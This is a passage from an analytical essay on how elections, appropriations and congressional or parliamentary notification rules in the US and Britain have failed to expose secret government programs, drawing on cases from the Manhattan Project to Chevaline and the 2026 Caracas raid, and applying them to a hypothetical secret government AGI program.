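Britain changes governments faster. Keir Starmer won the general election of July 4, 2024, and became prime minister the next day. Britain's gap in oversight comes before the vote, because Parliament dissolves about five weeks earlier. Ministers stay in office during the campaign, while the House of Commons has no members to question or dismiss them. By convention, ministers avoid major new commitments during this period, but the convention has little force if nobody outside the government can see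 what they are doing.

### Elections held without the facts

In three recent elections, voters lacked relevant information that other people already had. A newspaper held it back in one case, a court in another, and a prime minister in the third.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants that a 1978 law required. James Risen, a reporter at The New York Times, learned about the program in the late summer of 2004. As he recalls in The Intercept (2018), he and his colleague Eric Lichtblau had a draft story by the fall. Risen read the opening paragraphs over the phone to Michael Hayden, the agency's director, who gasped and said that whatever the agency was doing was legal and effective. The acting director of the CIA asked the paper not to publish but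 refused to confirm that the program existed. A week or two before the election, the reporters argued for publication at a meeting with Bill Keller, the executive editor, but the paper held the story.

Bush won on November 2, 2004, by 2.4 percentage points. The Times published its article on December 15, 2005, shortly before Risen was due to reveal the program in a book. By then Bush could not run again. The article said only that the paper had waited "a year". Keller did not give a fuller account of the timing until August 2006, according to Salon's *What the Times knew, and when it knew it* (2006). Readers therefore did not learn until 21 months after the election that the paper had drafts before the vote.

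Keller had serious reasons for holding the story. He told the paper's public editor that its sources before the election had not convinced him that the doubts about the program's legality were serious enough, and that a candidate deserves time to answer a damaging story before people vote. The administration had also assured him that everyone involved thought the program was legal. In fact, Justice Department leaders had threatened to resign over it that March. EFF, a digital rights group that has sued over the surveillance, says the government lied to the paper about this. It also notes that Hayden later admitted he could not prove that publication had harmed national security. Dean Baquet, who became executive editor in 2014, said he had grown much more skeptical of such requests (WGBH, 2014).

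The story might not have cost Bush the 2004 election. Keller thought it might even have helped him, since the public reaction in 2005 was so mixed. But if it had run before the election, voters could have decided for themselves whether it mattered. By 2005 they had no further vote on Bush.

In February 2022 someone working for Britain's Ministry of Defence mistakenly emailed out a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban for having worked with British forces. The ministry discovered the breach in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. It asked the High Court for an injunction, and on September 1 a judge granted a "superinjunction", which banned reporting of both the breach and the order itself. In April 2024 the government set up a secret scheme to bring some of the people on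 the list to Britain. A different judge ruled in May that the superinjunction should end, but the government appealed and the Court of Appeal kept it in place.

When Britain voted that July, the public did not know about the breach, the scheme or the order. The Conservatives lost for other reasons, and the new Labour government kept the secret for another year. The court lifted the order on July 15, 2025, when the ministry put the eventual cost of the scheme at about £850 million. Officials had a serious argument for secrecy, since they believed that publicity could get people on the list killed. But the case shows that a change of government does not necessarily end a secret program. The new ministers inherited the scheme and the reasons for hiding it, as the next president would inherit a secret AGI program.

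The third case involved a report that was publicly known to exist. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of British legislators who examine the intelligence agencies, finished a report on Russian activity against Britain in March 2019. After the usual security checks, it sent the report to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on October 17 for final clearance. The committee's chair, Dominic Grieve, said this normally took ten working days, while the government said the average was six weeks. Members pressed ministers about the report in the Commons on November 5, but Parliament dissolved the next day and the committee could no longer publish it.

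Johnson won the election on December 12 and cleared the report on December 13. Parliament took until July 2020 to form a new committee, which published the report on July 21. The report criticized the government for not looking for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, but it did not establish that any interference had succeeded. Publishing it before the election would probably have changed few votes. Still, Johnson could delay it without a court order or a plea to an editor, just by leaving it uncleared for three weeks, and he could blame ordinary procedure.

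### Later exposure, midterms and confidence votes

A leader who expects to be exposed after an election may behave well beforehand. This deterrent works best against conduct that lasts years, because the risk of exposure accumulates, and on leaders whose party will soon need votes again. It works poorly when the benefit is immediate and the leader can keep it after exposure. The wiretapping case also suggests that officials who fear exposure may try to prevent it without changing their conduct. Bush administration officials spent more than a year trying to stop the Times story while the program continued. They said they were protecting the program from terrorists, and they may have been sincere. Two days after the story appeared, Bush confirmed the program and defended it.

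Midterm elections can shorten the wait, because a new majority in Congress gains control of committees that can hold hearings and demand documents. But midterms do not remove the president, and they help only if the secret program is exposed before they take place. The wiretapping story appeared 11 months before the 2006 midterms, and Congress was already looking into the program early that year, as the hearings recorded in the U.S. Senate's *S. HRG. 109–500* show. Democrats won both chambers that November, mainly because of the Iraq war. In 2008, the Congress they controlled largely accepted the program, giving much of the surveillance a firmer legal basis and shielding the telephone companies from lawsuits.

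The period that Lifland and colleagues consider most dangerous falls between the midterms of November 2026 and those of 2030. Until November 2028, Americans can vote for members of Congress only in occasional special elections to fill vacancies. These elections matter if a majority is very small, or if the result frightens other members of the president's party.

British by-elections, which also fill single seats, can have that second effect. The Conservatives lost two on June 23, 2022, after months of revelations about parties that Boris Johnson's staff had held during the pandemic lockdowns. Two weeks later, many ministers resigned over another scandal, and Johnson announced that he would step down. His party removed him only after the press had exposed the conduct.

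A confidence vote in the House of Commons can be faster still, since a prime minister who loses one must resign or call an election. The Commons last brought down a government this way on March 28, 1979, when James Callaghan's Labour government lost by 311 votes to 310. Voters chose a new government five weeks later. A confidence vote could stop an irreversible act if members learned of the plan in time, though it works best against a government with a small majority or none.

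Members also need a reason to vote against the government. From September 2023 until Parliament dissolved in May 2024, the Commons could have voted the government out over the Afghan scheme, but hardly any members knew about the breach. John Healey, then Labour's defense spokesman, was an exception because ministers gave him a partial briefing in December 2023. He could vote against the government, but the court order barred him from telling his colleagues why they should do the same.

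## How legislatures fund programs they are not told about

The US and British legislatures have both funded nuclear weapons programs that most of their members knew little or nothing about. They did so despite their power over public spending, which ought to survive secrecy better than an election does, because even a secret program needs money. In both countries, the executive must get the legislature's approval every year to spend public money, far more often than it has to face voters.

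### From the Constitution to the classified annex

The US Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money unless Congress has appropriated it, or set it aside by law. The same clause requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of its spending from time to time. Congress can appropriate money for a vaguely described purpose, and the clause does not define how detailed the account must be, so a secret budget does not clearly violate it.

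A secret program now usually gets its money in five steps.

1. An agency describes the program in classified budget documents and sends them to the few committees that handle defense and intelligence.
2. Those committees agree on an amount and record it in a classified annex, a secret supplement to the bill.
3. The public text of the bill gives a much larger sum under a general heading, such as Air Force procurement.
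4. The full House and Senate vote on the bill as a whole.
5. The executive passes the money to the agency that will spend it, which may not be the one named in the bill.

Members outside those committees can usually ask to read the annex in a secure room, but few do. A member who objects to something in it cannot explain why in open debate, and can vote against it only by voting against the whole bill, which also funds troops' pay. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that legislators have little political incentive to become experts on intelligence and find it hard to use their budget powers over it (cited in Nedal and Schramm, *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, 2025).

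Since 2007, the law has required the US government to publish the total budget for national intelligence. Together with military intelligence, it came to $106.3 billion in fiscal year 2024. Nobody could tell from that figure whether it included money for a secret AGI program.

### The Manhattan Project

The US government made its first payment for atomic research, $6,000, in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In October 1941 President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, his chief science adviser, that he would find the funds for a larger effort, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Officials then paid for the bomb with money that Congress had voted for other purposes, including the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers, as Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the funding,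 explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. By 1944 officials feared that Germany might be ahead and that diverted money would no longer be enough.

Officials overseeing the Manhattan Project decided to ask for $800 million without telling most of Congress what it was for. In February 1944 Vannevar Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, explained the project to Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House leaders of both parties. Stimson and Bush briefed a few senators in June. One senator was invited by phone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. The officials asked the legislators they briefed to hide the money and prevent any debate about it.

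The $800 million went into that year's military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody asked about it. She estimates that seven or eight of the 531 legislators knew the secret. Rayburn once saw one of them talking to a reporter. He took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter kept quiet.

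In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) told Stimson that 120,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project and that members of Congress, who were hearing about it from constituents, were growing restless because they could learn nothing officially. Two weeks earlier, in a closed session, he had asked a House subcommittee to let the War Department move more money into "expediting production". He said that the project was extremely secret, that the president had ordered it, and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several further questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

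Some members pressed harder. Senator Harry Truman's committee, which investigated waste in war spending, decided to visit the plutonium plant near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused to allow it, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Truman got a proper explanation only after he became president in April 1945.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was more stubborn. Patterson had talked him out of a visit in 1944. In February 1945 Engel said he had a duty to find out what the department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself, and he criticized Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. The House was due to debate the department's request within days. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of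 spending on items such as land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a trip that needed the president's personal approval.

Engel got as far as he did because the department needed a funding vote that week, which gave him leverage. But Patterson offered him only evidence about waste, and a legislator can use such evidence to judge whether a road to a factory cost too much without learning what the factory makes.

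The project cost about $2 billion, and 60 percent of that had been spent by the time Patterson wrote his memo. Leaders of both parties had agreed to the secrecy, and most members would probably have voted for the bomb in wartime if they had known about it. But the same method would have worked for a program that most of them opposed. The method also outlasted the war. Edmondson cites the journalist Tim Weiner's view that the 1944 line was the first "black budget", and that the Air Force's accounts later hid many other secret activities.

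### Attlee's bomb and Chevaline

British ministers ask the House of Commons for money in documents called Estimates, which set out planned spending by department. The Commons almost never refuses, so the Estimates are useful mainly for what members can learn from them.

In October 1946 two senior ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, argued unsuccessfully in a cabinet committee that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a plant to produce uranium for a bomb. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers authorized work on atomic weapons on January 8, 1947, in a new committee that met only once and did not include Dalton or Cripps. *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on the British government's history blog, says it was "no coincidence" that the two were absent. The secrecy therefore shut out critics in the cabinet as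 well as in Parliament.

Clement Attlee's government told the Commons in May 1948 that it was developing atomic weapons, but said that giving more detail would not be in the public interest. Voters therefore knew about the program at the general elections of 1950 and 1951, but not what it cost. According to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, Winston Churchill was amazed to find, after returning as prime minister in 1951, that Attlee's government had hidden a budget of £100 million from Parliament.

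Churchill then continued the practice. In October 1952, a few weeks after the first British test, the Labour member Emrys Hughes asked him how he would give Parliament more control over such spending. Churchill replied that he was "content to be guided by the precedent created by the previous Government", according to Hansard (1952), the official record of parliamentary debates. Another member objected that the current year's Estimates for the Ministry of Supply contained exactly £100 million, which anyone could have looked up. That objection is fair for 1952, but it does not show that members could have recognized the bomb's cost in earlier years. When Hughes asked for the figures for 1951 to 1955, a minister refused, saying he did not think any government had made a practice of revealing them, according to Hansard (1956).

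Chevaline, an upgrade to the Polaris missiles on British submarines, stayed secret for longer. It was meant to get their warheads past the Soviet defenses around Moscow. Harold Wilson's Labour government ordered studies in December 1967. Edward Heath's Conservative government approved full development in October 1973, and Wilson kept the project going after returning to office in 1974. Labour's manifesto for the October 1974 election renounced "any intention of moving towards a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons". Six weeks after winning, Wilson told the full cabinet that the planned improvements to Polaris were "relatively cheap" and did not involve a new generation of missiles. This was narrowly consistent with the manifesto, but people who had voted on the strength of that promise did not know about the upgrade.

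The government estimated the cost at £240 million in 1974. By 1977 the estimate had risen to £810 million, and Wilson's successor, James Callaghan, decided with a small group of ministers to continue. On January 24, 1980, eight months after the Conservatives returned to power, Defence Secretary Francis Pym told the Commons the project's name and its cost of about £1,000 million. He described the debate as the first in the Commons on nuclear weapons for 15 years (Hansard, 1980). Britain had held four general elections since the studies began. Stoddart and Baylis (2003), in *Britain and the Chevaline Project*, write that the secret had been kept even from many cabinet members in four governments.

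Ministers blamed inflation for part of the increase. Retail prices rose about 2.4-fold between 1974 and 1980, so inflation alone would have raised £240 million to roughly £580 million. Most of the remaining £420 million was real growth in cost, and Parliament had no chance to question it while it was happening.

When Pym spoke, development was almost complete and spending had passed its peak, so the Commons had little spending left to refuse. A week later he declined to give a year-by-year breakdown of the spending because it might reveal the project's timetable (Hansard 1980). In January 1982 a member of the House of Lords asked which heading of the Estimates had contained the money. The minister did not answer, and he could not say when the government had first told Parliament about the project (Hansard 1982).

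British legislators still complain about such gaps. In April 2024 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, called for a new committee to review secret spending, including on nuclear weapons and special forces (Wired-GOV, *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending*, 2024). The Ministry of Defence spent £10.9 billion on its nuclear programs in 2024–25, or 18 percent of the defense budget. The committee found that Parliament still could not see enough of where this money went (UK Defence Journal, *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*).

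### A taxpayer asks for the accounts

In 1967 William Richardson, a Pennsylvania taxpayer, asked the US government for the account of CIA spending that he believed the Constitution required it to publish. The Treasury sent him its general accounts and said it had nothing more.

The CIA Act of 1949 lets the agency receive money that Congress appropriated to other departments, despite the usual limits on such transfers. It also lets the agency account for confidential spending "solely on the certificate of the Director", with the director's signature in place of receipts. Congress passed the act without a full public explanation because the House committee in charge of the bill said much of the relevant information was too confidential to include in its report.

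Richardson sued, and an appeals court allowed the case to proceed, partly because he could not challenge an appropriation that he knew nothing about. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *United States v. Richardson* (1974). The majority held that he had not shown the concrete personal injury required for standing, the right to bring a case. The Court did not decide whether the secret budget was constitutional.

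Richardson had argued that without the figures he could not follow what the government was doing or vote properly. The majority called this a "generalized grievance" because every citizen shared it. It acknowledged the argument that if Richardson could not sue, nobody could, but said this supported leaving the subject to Congress and ultimately to the political process. It said citizens who disliked the arrangement could still express their views "at the polls".

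The Court thus told Richardson, who said he lacked the information to vote properly, that his remedy was to vote. The reasoning is only partly circular, because he knew that Congress had allowed the CIA to hide its spending and could vote against members who supported that law. Congress eventually changed the rules in 2007, 33 years after the ruling, when it required the government to publish total intelligence spending, as a national commission had recommended after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The public still got little more than a total. Elections can change how much the government must publish, but voters still cannot judge a particular program that it keeps secret.

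The majority also noted that Congress could demand any accounting it wanted and, within constitutional limits, could give citizens the right to sue for it. The Court later allowed a similar suit in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), by voters seeking information that they said a campaign finance law required a political group to disclose. Congress could write a similar disclosure law for secret budgets, but it would have to overcome objections from the agencies concerned and probably from the committee members who already see the figures.

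### When private investors pay for the computing

The American and British governments had to develop their nuclear weapons themselves, so they needed public money long before they had a usable weapon. Private investors are paying to develop frontier AI. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing. By comparison, federal agencies have committed a little over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier AI companies were worth at most $800 million in total.

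These figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's commitments may stretch over many years and the government also spends on AI in other ways. Still, the Manhattan Project's $2 billion would be roughly $35 billion at today's prices, so Anthropic alone has committed about 25 times as much.

A government can use systems like these without paying to build them. It can buy access by contract, using money from a general budget for software or operations. It can use the Defense Production Act to order a company to put government work first, paying for the work but not for the data centers. Or it can agree with a company to test the company's models before release, perhaps at almost no cost.

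Government access to AI models can already be very cheap. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1. Those offers were for ordinary office work, and the companies presumably hoped to win paying customers later. But an appropriations committee would probably not notice a secret agreement on similar terms.

Older laws address part of this problem by generally barring federal agencies from adding outside money to their budgets or accepting voluntary services, which could let them escape congressional control of their spending. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, interprets the ban on voluntary services as aimed at people who might later demand payment, so it usually doesn't cover a company that agrees in writing beforehand to work for free.

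Even with free access to a model, a government running a secret AGI program would still need cleared staff, secure buildings, connections to classified data and, for heavy use, a great deal of computing time. These require public money, so Congress would still have legal power over the program. But the cost might be too small to attract attention. Suppose a program employed 1,000 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, and spent $2 billion a year on secure computing. The total of $2.4 billion would be about 2 percent of the 2024 intelligence budget. The committees that read the classified documents could find the program if the agency described it honestly, but other members would have no reason to suspect it existed.

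The Manhattan Project was also hard to hide from members of Congress because it took over land and employed so many of their constituents. A company's commercial data center already has an innocent explanation, even if some of its machines do secret work. The program Aschenbrenner imagines, with trillions of dollars from Congress, would be much more conspicuous. Congress would therefore have more financial control over an openly nationalized project than over secret use of a private one.

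Refusing money would also do less to stop a secret AGI program that relied on a company's model than it would have done to stop the Manhattan Project. The United States would not have had an atomic bomb in 1945 if Congress had stopped funding the project in 1944, but the company's model would still exist after a funding cut, and officials could seek access to it under another agreement.

Private funding brings in lenders and shareholders, who want to know how a company uses its data centers. Anthropic, for example, published its commitments as it prepared to sell shares to the public. But securities law makes an exception for national security. If an authorized agency head gives a company a written directive, the company's work under it is exempt from the usual rules on accurate books and internal accounting controls. President George W. Bush gave the director of national intelligence the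 power to issue these directives in 2006. Agency heads who use the exemption must send a yearly summary to the House and Senate intelligence committees, but they do not have to tell shareholders or the rest of Congress.

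## Who in a legislature is told, and what they may do with it

US law requires the executive to tell some members of Congress about its secret programs and operations. Who is told, and how soon, depends on the kind of secret. Those told most often are the members of the two intelligence committees, around 40 of the 535 legislators. The U.S. Code's *General Congressional oversight provisions*, now section 3091 of Title 50, require the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but do not require their approval before an activity begins.

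### Findings and the Gang of Eight

The strictest rules apply to covert action, which is government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US role. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) requires the president to sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and write the finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an action that has already taken place or authorize a breach of the Constitution or a statute. It must name every agency with a significant role and disclose whether outside parties will take part. Contractors do not count as outside parties, so a finding could leave out an AI company working under a government contract.

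The president normally reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", the president may limit the report to eight people, known as the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this arrangement dates only from 1980, during the Iran hostage crisis.

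In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to replace the Gang of Eight procedure. The White House threatened a veto, and the House accepted a milder Senate version, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* recounts. Since that compromise, the president has had to tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days the president must either show them the finding or give the Gang of Eight written reasons for continuing to withhold it. The law does not limit how many times a president may extend the withholding this way.

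A president can also tell nobody beforehand. The president must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the law doesn't define "timely". In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that authorized secret missile shipments to Iran and did not report it to Congress. Several months later, CIA Director William Casey reportedly signed an agreement to notify the Senate committee before an operation first supplied significant military equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The committees learned of the missiles that November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed the dealings with Iran. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to give notice within a few days but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. Congress tightened the law in 1991 but still set no deadline.

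### Special access programs

Secret programs and secret operations are covered by different laws. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees and waited 30 days. The section also requires yearly reports on each program's purpose and cost, though a note to the statute lists these among reports due to end in 2021.

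The secretary of defense can waive the duty to include particular information if including it would harm national security. The details then go only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and of the two defense appropriations subcommittees, at most 12 people. The secretary must still notify the full committees before the program starts, but the statute does not specify how much that notice must reveal. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear warheads, can also waive the 30-day wait.

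Intelligence agencies have their own version of the special access program, called the controlled access program. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires an agency to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders before creating one. The director of national intelligence must also brief them on each program at least twice a year. Under section 3348 of Title 50, civilian departments report their special access programs to the party leaders and to the committees that oversee them.

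In 2022 Congress added a catch-all section to the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*. It applies to secret programs anywhere else in the government, including any "established at the direction of the President". The agency in charge must notify the four party leaders, wait 30 days, and brief them before spending any money. This section would probably cover a secret AGI program run from the White House. But it requires telling fewer people than any of the other statutes do, and those leaders also have to manage all the business of their chambers.

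### The label decides who hears

The same AI system could come under several of these laws, depending on who builds it and what officials do with it.

| Activity | Likely label | Who in Congress hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon builds the system | Special access program | Armed services and appropriations committees, with details only to their leaders if waived | 30 days before the start |
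| An intelligence agency builds it | Controlled access program | Intelligence and appropriations committees, party leaders | Before the agency creates the program |
| The White House builds it outside any department | Program not covered by other laws | Four party leaders | 30 days before the start |
| An agency reads foreign messages with it | Intelligence collection | Intelligence committees, or by custom only their four leaders | Generally within 14 days of a decision that it is reportable |
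| The CIA spreads disguised propaganda abroad with it | Covert action | Intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight | Beforehand, or "in a timely fashion" |
| The military disrupts a foreign network with it | Sensitive military cyber operation | Armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours afterward |

Developing the model would probably not be covert action, because training it in an American data center does not by itself influence conditions abroad. Spying with the model would probably not be either, because the definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. The definition also excludes "traditional" military activities, a term that no statute defines.

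The executive chooses how to label its secret activities, and the label affects which committees examine them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), each intelligence agency determines which of its activities, other than covert action, it must report. The military runs operations that resemble covert action but labels them traditional military activities or "operational preparation of the environment", which covers groundwork such as scouting a target. The House Intelligence Committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon used the second label wherever "a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". The intelligence committees often did not examine activities labeled this way, and the armed services committees could not be expected to police intelligence work outside their field.

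Congress widened the military exception with a 2018 law that classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, partly so that the Pentagon could avoid the heavier oversight of covert action. Lawmakers thought the old rules had kept the military from defending the country properly. This matters for AGI because much of what a government might do with such a system abroad would happen on computer networks. Online propaganda could count as either covert action or a traditional military activity. Secret efforts to sway a foreign public before a military operation normally need a finding, but the 2018 law includes "information operations" among permitted military activities.

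The rules for reporting covert action fit domestic use worst. The statute bans any covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. But covert action by definition aims to influence conditions abroad, so a program aimed only at Americans would not be covert action and would not need a presidential finding. Other laws might forbid such a program. The president must promptly report illegal intelligence activities to the intelligence committees, but only after someone in the executive branch has concluded that the activity is illegal. Several committees might also claim responsibility for overseeing the program. According to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration*, both the judiciary and intelligence committees said they were responsible for overseeing the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping.

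An AI program can also change a great deal after Congress has heard about it. The president must report any "significant change" in an approved covert action. When judging whether a new undertaking is significant, the president must consider factors such as risk to life, cost and the need for new legal authority, but the list does not include an increase in the system's capabilities. Officials could replace a model with a far more capable one at the same price and under the same authority, and reasonably conclude that they had nothing new to report.

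### The raid on Caracas

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that used more than 150 aircraft. The administration told no members of Congress beforehand. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he got his first call at 4 a.m. (The Washington Times, 2026). Key members received a short written notice late that morning (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

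President Trump said Congress was not told about the Maduro raid in advance because "We don't want leakers" (Axios, *Trump faces quick criticism from Democrats over Maduro capture*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the raid depended on conditions that officials checked night after night, so they could not have told Congress when it would happen (The Washington Times). Johnson added that even gathering the Gang of Eight during the holidays would have "set off alerts" and endangered troops. A letter released by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) asked why, in that case, the administration had consulted oil companies, in Trump's words, "before and after" the operation.

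The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The administration called the raid a law enforcement operation with military support. The law professor Michael Glennon told Jacobson (2026), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the covert action statute did not apply because the government never meant to hide its role. Jacobson also notes that in June 2025 the administration told Republicans, but not Democrats, that it was about to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, even though the Gang of Eight includes both parties to keep a president from confiding only in allies.

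What officials had told Congress two months earlier was arguably more serious than the lack of notice. In November 2025 the Senate debated a resolution to prohibit hostilities against Venezuela. At a classified briefing, Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly indicated that the administration was not preparing to strike the country and had no proper legal argument for doing so. The resolution failed. *Measuring Congressional Sentiment Toward the Maduro Strike* (Hulme, Irajpanah and Kenealy, 2026) concludes that the administration seemingly deceived its most worried Republican allies to avoid losing the vote. The plans may instead have changed after the briefing, but members had no way to check.

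Hulme and colleagues draw a fairly hopeful lesson from this. They argue that an administration that works this hard to prevent a vote must fear the result, so Republicans in Congress have leverage if they choose to use it. That seems right for a military campaign everybody could see coming. Congress learned of the raid within hours because nobody could have concealed it. But a president who failed to report a secret use of AGI might never have to explain why.

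### What a briefed member can do

On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about the warrantless wiretapping program. Rockefeller sent Cheney a handwritten letter the same day, saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or lawyers, he felt unable to fully evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. The program continued, and he released the letter only in December 2005, after The New York Times exposed the wiretapping.

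The restrictions he described are typical of the most limited briefings. Officials usually speak to members without their staff, do not let them take notes away, and forbid them to discuss the subject even with other members of their committee. Some of these briefings have no basis in statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the intelligence committees have accepted the custom of telling only their four leaders about sensitive collection programs. In January 2006 the Service advised that limiting notice of the wiretapping to a few leaders appeared inconsistent with the law, because the program collected intelligence and was not covert action.

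Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, had little sympathy for Rockefeller, saying that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Private objections sometimes work. In 2004 Time magazine reported that the administration had scaled back a secret plan to influence Iraq's elections after Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, protested. But a member who can't persuade the White House needs colleagues' votes, and has to ask for them without explaining why.

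The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause offers a way around this by providing that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel called a night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, and put the rest into the record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel and his aides for what they did at the meeting, but did not protect his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

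A senator could describe a secret AGI program on the Senate floor, and the executive could not prosecute the senator for it. The Senate could still censure the senator, take away committee seats or, by a two-thirds vote, expel the senator. Officials would probably also stop sharing secrets with that senator, and perhaps with the committee. Many members also think that one legislator should not decide alone which secrets to publish. A senator would have to be very sure of the facts to take the risk, which is hard after a restricted briefing.

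Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, tried to hint that the government was secretly using the Patriot Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In May 2011, as the Senate prepared to extend parts of the act, he warned that when Americans learned how the government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The Senate passed the extension by 72 votes to 23. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so. The public learned of the collection from a leak that June, two years after Wyden's first warning and seven months after re-electing President Obama.

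The Senate has had a procedure for releasing secrets since 1976, when it created the Intelligence Committee under Senate Resolution 400. The committee votes to disclose the information and notifies the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing. If the president objects, the committee can refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to overrule a president. In 2018 the House committee used a similar rule to release a memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but Trump wanted it published. Both procedures require a committee majority, so they are of little use to the minority party or to a Gang of Eight member whose committee colleagues have not seen the finding.

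### Few votes in oversight

Members could demand wider briefings and better staff, but voters would rarely reward them for it. Amy Zegart and Julie Quinn argued in 2010 that congressional oversight of intelligence is generally ineffective, or, in Nedal and Schramm's words, ineffective "by design". Legislators want to be re-elected, but intelligence work wins them no gratitude from constituents, involves few interest groups and gives them little they can mention in a campaign. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, told Zegart that no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved by serving on an intelligence committee.

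Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* compares the intelligence committees with other committees. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including closed ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. From 1985 to 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 161 for the Banking Committee. Of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 4 percent dealt with foreign policy of any kind.

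The House also limits how long members may serve on its intelligence committee, as the Senate did until 2005. Only 5 percent of the House committee's members served for ten years or more, compared with 32 percent on the Armed Services Committee. Critics of the limits say members leave just as they start to understand the subject. Defenders say the limits stop members from growing too close to the agencies. But Zegart points out that Congress does not apply this reasoning to the armed services committees, which seem to face the same danger.

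The counts are weak evidence about the quality of oversight. An intelligence committee does much of its work through one large annual bill and informal contact between staff and agencies, and Zegart acknowledges that such figures give an incomplete picture. They are also about two decades old. Her account of incentives is more convincing, because it explains why Congress has left known problems unfixed under both parties. She argues that even full and immediate briefings would probably not improve oversight much, since members need expertise to ask good questions. AI would be a very hard subject for them.

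AGI may attract more political interest than spy satellites. AI companies, unions and civil liberties groups already lobby Congress about it in public, so a member could build a career on the subject. However, those groups would know little about a classified program, and the member could not share what a briefing had revealed. Nedal and Schramm also think Zegart and Quinn underestimate Congress, because legislators' public attention to covert action can restrain presidents even when formal oversight is weak.

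### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain has one committee for this work, with nine members drawn from both houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates the members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house then votes on them. Ministers cannot serve. The committee elects its own chair. But when it chose Julian Lewis over Boris Johnson's favored candidate in July 2020, the Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary party for several months.

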